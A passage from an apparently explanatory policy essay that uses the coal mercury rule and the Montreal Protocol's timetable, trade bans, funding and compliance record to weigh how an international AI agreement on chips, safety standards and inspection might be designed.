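Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, estimated *p*. They studied a federal rule limiting mercury and other toxic emissions, which the EPA finalised in 2012 and planned to enforce by 2016. Opponents challenged the rule in court. Some states had their own rules, which were much less uncertain. They compared how often coal generators closed under the state and federal rules to infer how likely owners thought the federal rule was to take effect.

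The estimates fell from 100% in 2012 to 43% in 2014, then rose to 99.9% in 2015. They depend on a model of when owners would close a generator or buy equipment, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In the invented example with a finished standard and some inspection, a *p* of 0.43 gives a saving of 19.35, just below the cost of 20.

Settling doubt about a rule early does not always reduce harm. In later figures, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that settling early whether the rule would apply would have raised generators' profits by $1.39 billion but increased pollution costs by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. Many generators were close to shutting down, and the risk of having to buy equipment helped push some to close. If closure had been unlikely, early certainty would have reduced pollution. Similarly, doubt about an AI rule might make a company less likely to buy safeguards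 but more likely to drop a risky product.

A secure data centre is more like a scrubber than safety testing is. If a rule never arrives, a company can give its testers other work, so it should have less reason to delay hiring them than to delay building the data centre.

### Montreal's firm dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had firmer dates than any of these rules. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Negotiators set limits and trade bans before agreeing how to deal with members that broke them. According to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, the United States proposed a detailed procedure near the end of the talks, but negotiators had neither the time nor the consensus to settle it. The treaty left the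 task to the members' first meeting.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the treaty |
| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect |
| July 1989 | Industrial countries freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels |
| January 1990 | Deadline for members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members |
| June 1990 | Members adopt an interim non-compliance procedure and agree to create a fund for developing countries |
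| November 1992 | Members adopt the full procedure |
| July 1993 | Original date for a 20% cut in CFCs |
| July 1998 | Original date for a 50% cut in CFCs |

The freeze began nearly a year before members had any procedure for handling violations, and more than three years before they had the full procedure. But a freeze is a mild limit, and the full procedure was ready before the first cut was due, so the gap came when members had the least reason to cheat.

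The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) made its dates hard to postpone. The 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of members' consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits was a little easier, requiring a two-thirds vote by members representing half of consumption. The change would normally bind all members six months after they received notice.

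Members of the Montreal Protocol did tighten its limits. Industrial countries had to eliminate CFCs, apart from a few essential uses, by 1996, two years before the original deadline for halving them. A company that had waited for a postponement would have had less time than it expected. US medical providers had the opposite experience.

Companies also knew what the treaty required. An annex listed eight chemicals and weighted each by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6 and a tonne of halon-1301 as 10. A country's consumption is its weighted production plus imports minus exports. If a country produced 1,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986, imported 200 and exported 300, its consumption was 900. The 20% cut would lower its limit to 720, and the 50% cut would lower it to 450.

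### Why countries joined

By the end of 1988, 30 governments had ratified or acceded to the protocol, counting the European Economic Community as one. Another 20 followed in 1989 as the deadline for the import ban approached, and eventually almost every country joined. Victor thinks the threat of trade restrictions helps explain this growth.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members needed no inspectors, because anyone could see whether a country had joined. Countries that stayed out therefore faced a predictable penalty before members had a way to deal with cheating among themselves. From 1993, exporting countries could no longer subtract sales to non-members from their own consumption, so those sales counted against their allowance. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used trade limits in a similar way.

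A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it kept to the limits anyway. By the end of 1995, the compliance committee had considered data from 22 such states and accepted 13.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person had a further reason to join, because they could apply each limit ten years later than other countries. Their freeze was due in 1999 instead of 1989. Since they knew that date from the start, the delay gave them more time without leading them to expect further delays.

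The 1987 text promised only to help arrange money for developing countries. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund that paid these countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the inequality, the trade ban raised *F* and the fund lowered *k*.

The order of steps can't explain all of the treaty's growth, because the treaty had other advantages. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and some large producers expected to profit from selling the replacements.

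### Checking after the limits

Verification was the weakest part of the treaty. By 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others had not supplied the baseline figures against which members would measure their cuts. The ten-member compliance committee spent most of its first years chasing missing data. By the time Victor wrote, neither the secretariat nor any party to the treaty had formally challenged the accuracy of a country's figures.

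The committee asked 16 governments that persistently failed to report to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. The threat of losing money brought a faster response. When the committee recommended ending Mauritania's special status as a developing country, which would have cut off its access to the fund, Mauritania supplied its data within days.

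The phase-outs also made the chemicals valuable to smugglers. US customs officers found importers with false papers that described newly made chemicals as recycled, a method familiar to chip smugglers. Members later made import and export licences mandatory, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes.

Setting limits first also seems to have weakened the compliance procedure. Victor concludes that the final version was weaker because governments that doubted they could keep the limits helped write it. The United States proposed a detailed procedure in 1987 but became less supportive from 1990, because it did not want to risk being found in breach of the agreement on payments to the fund. Governments that adopt AI controls first and negotiate inspection later could face the same problem, since by then each can guess what inspectors would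 find.

### What AI shares with ozone

| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of companies made most CFCs | A few companies make advanced chips, but many people can run a trained model |
| Available substitutes | Other chemicals could do most of the same jobs | Less capable models can do some of the work, and Chinese chips can partly replace US ones |
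| Easy measurement | Officials could count tonnes, and scientists could detect the gases in the air | Inspectors can count chips, but tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable |
| Small strategic cost | Switching early cost mainly money | Slowing down could cost a country its lead over a rival |

AI most resembles the ozone case in its chip supply, although Trager and colleagues point out that access to computing power is much more widely spread. If an agreement limited chip exports to its members, membership would be as visible as it was under the ozone treaty, but members would still need inspectors to check whether other members met an AI safety standard.

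Better substitutes made the ozone treaty's limits easier to keep, because a refrigerator maker could switch to another chemical and keep its customers. In AI, substitutes have almost the opposite effect. A Chinese lab that switches to Chinese chips escapes the US control and can keep training the same kind of model, so better Chinese chips would make the threat of losing US ones less serious.

Measurement is also much harder for AI, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air as CFC production does. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although nearly all production should have stopped by 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitors outside a country could therefore detect a violation that did not appear in its official figures.

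An AI treaty could adopt some of the ozone treaty's help for developing countries. It could exempt states with little computing power, much as the ozone limits gave countries with low consumption more time to comply, and members could pay for poorer states' regulators or give them access to computing power. Such aid would be much less persuasive to the United States or China, which can afford to comply but may fear that the other will pull ahead.
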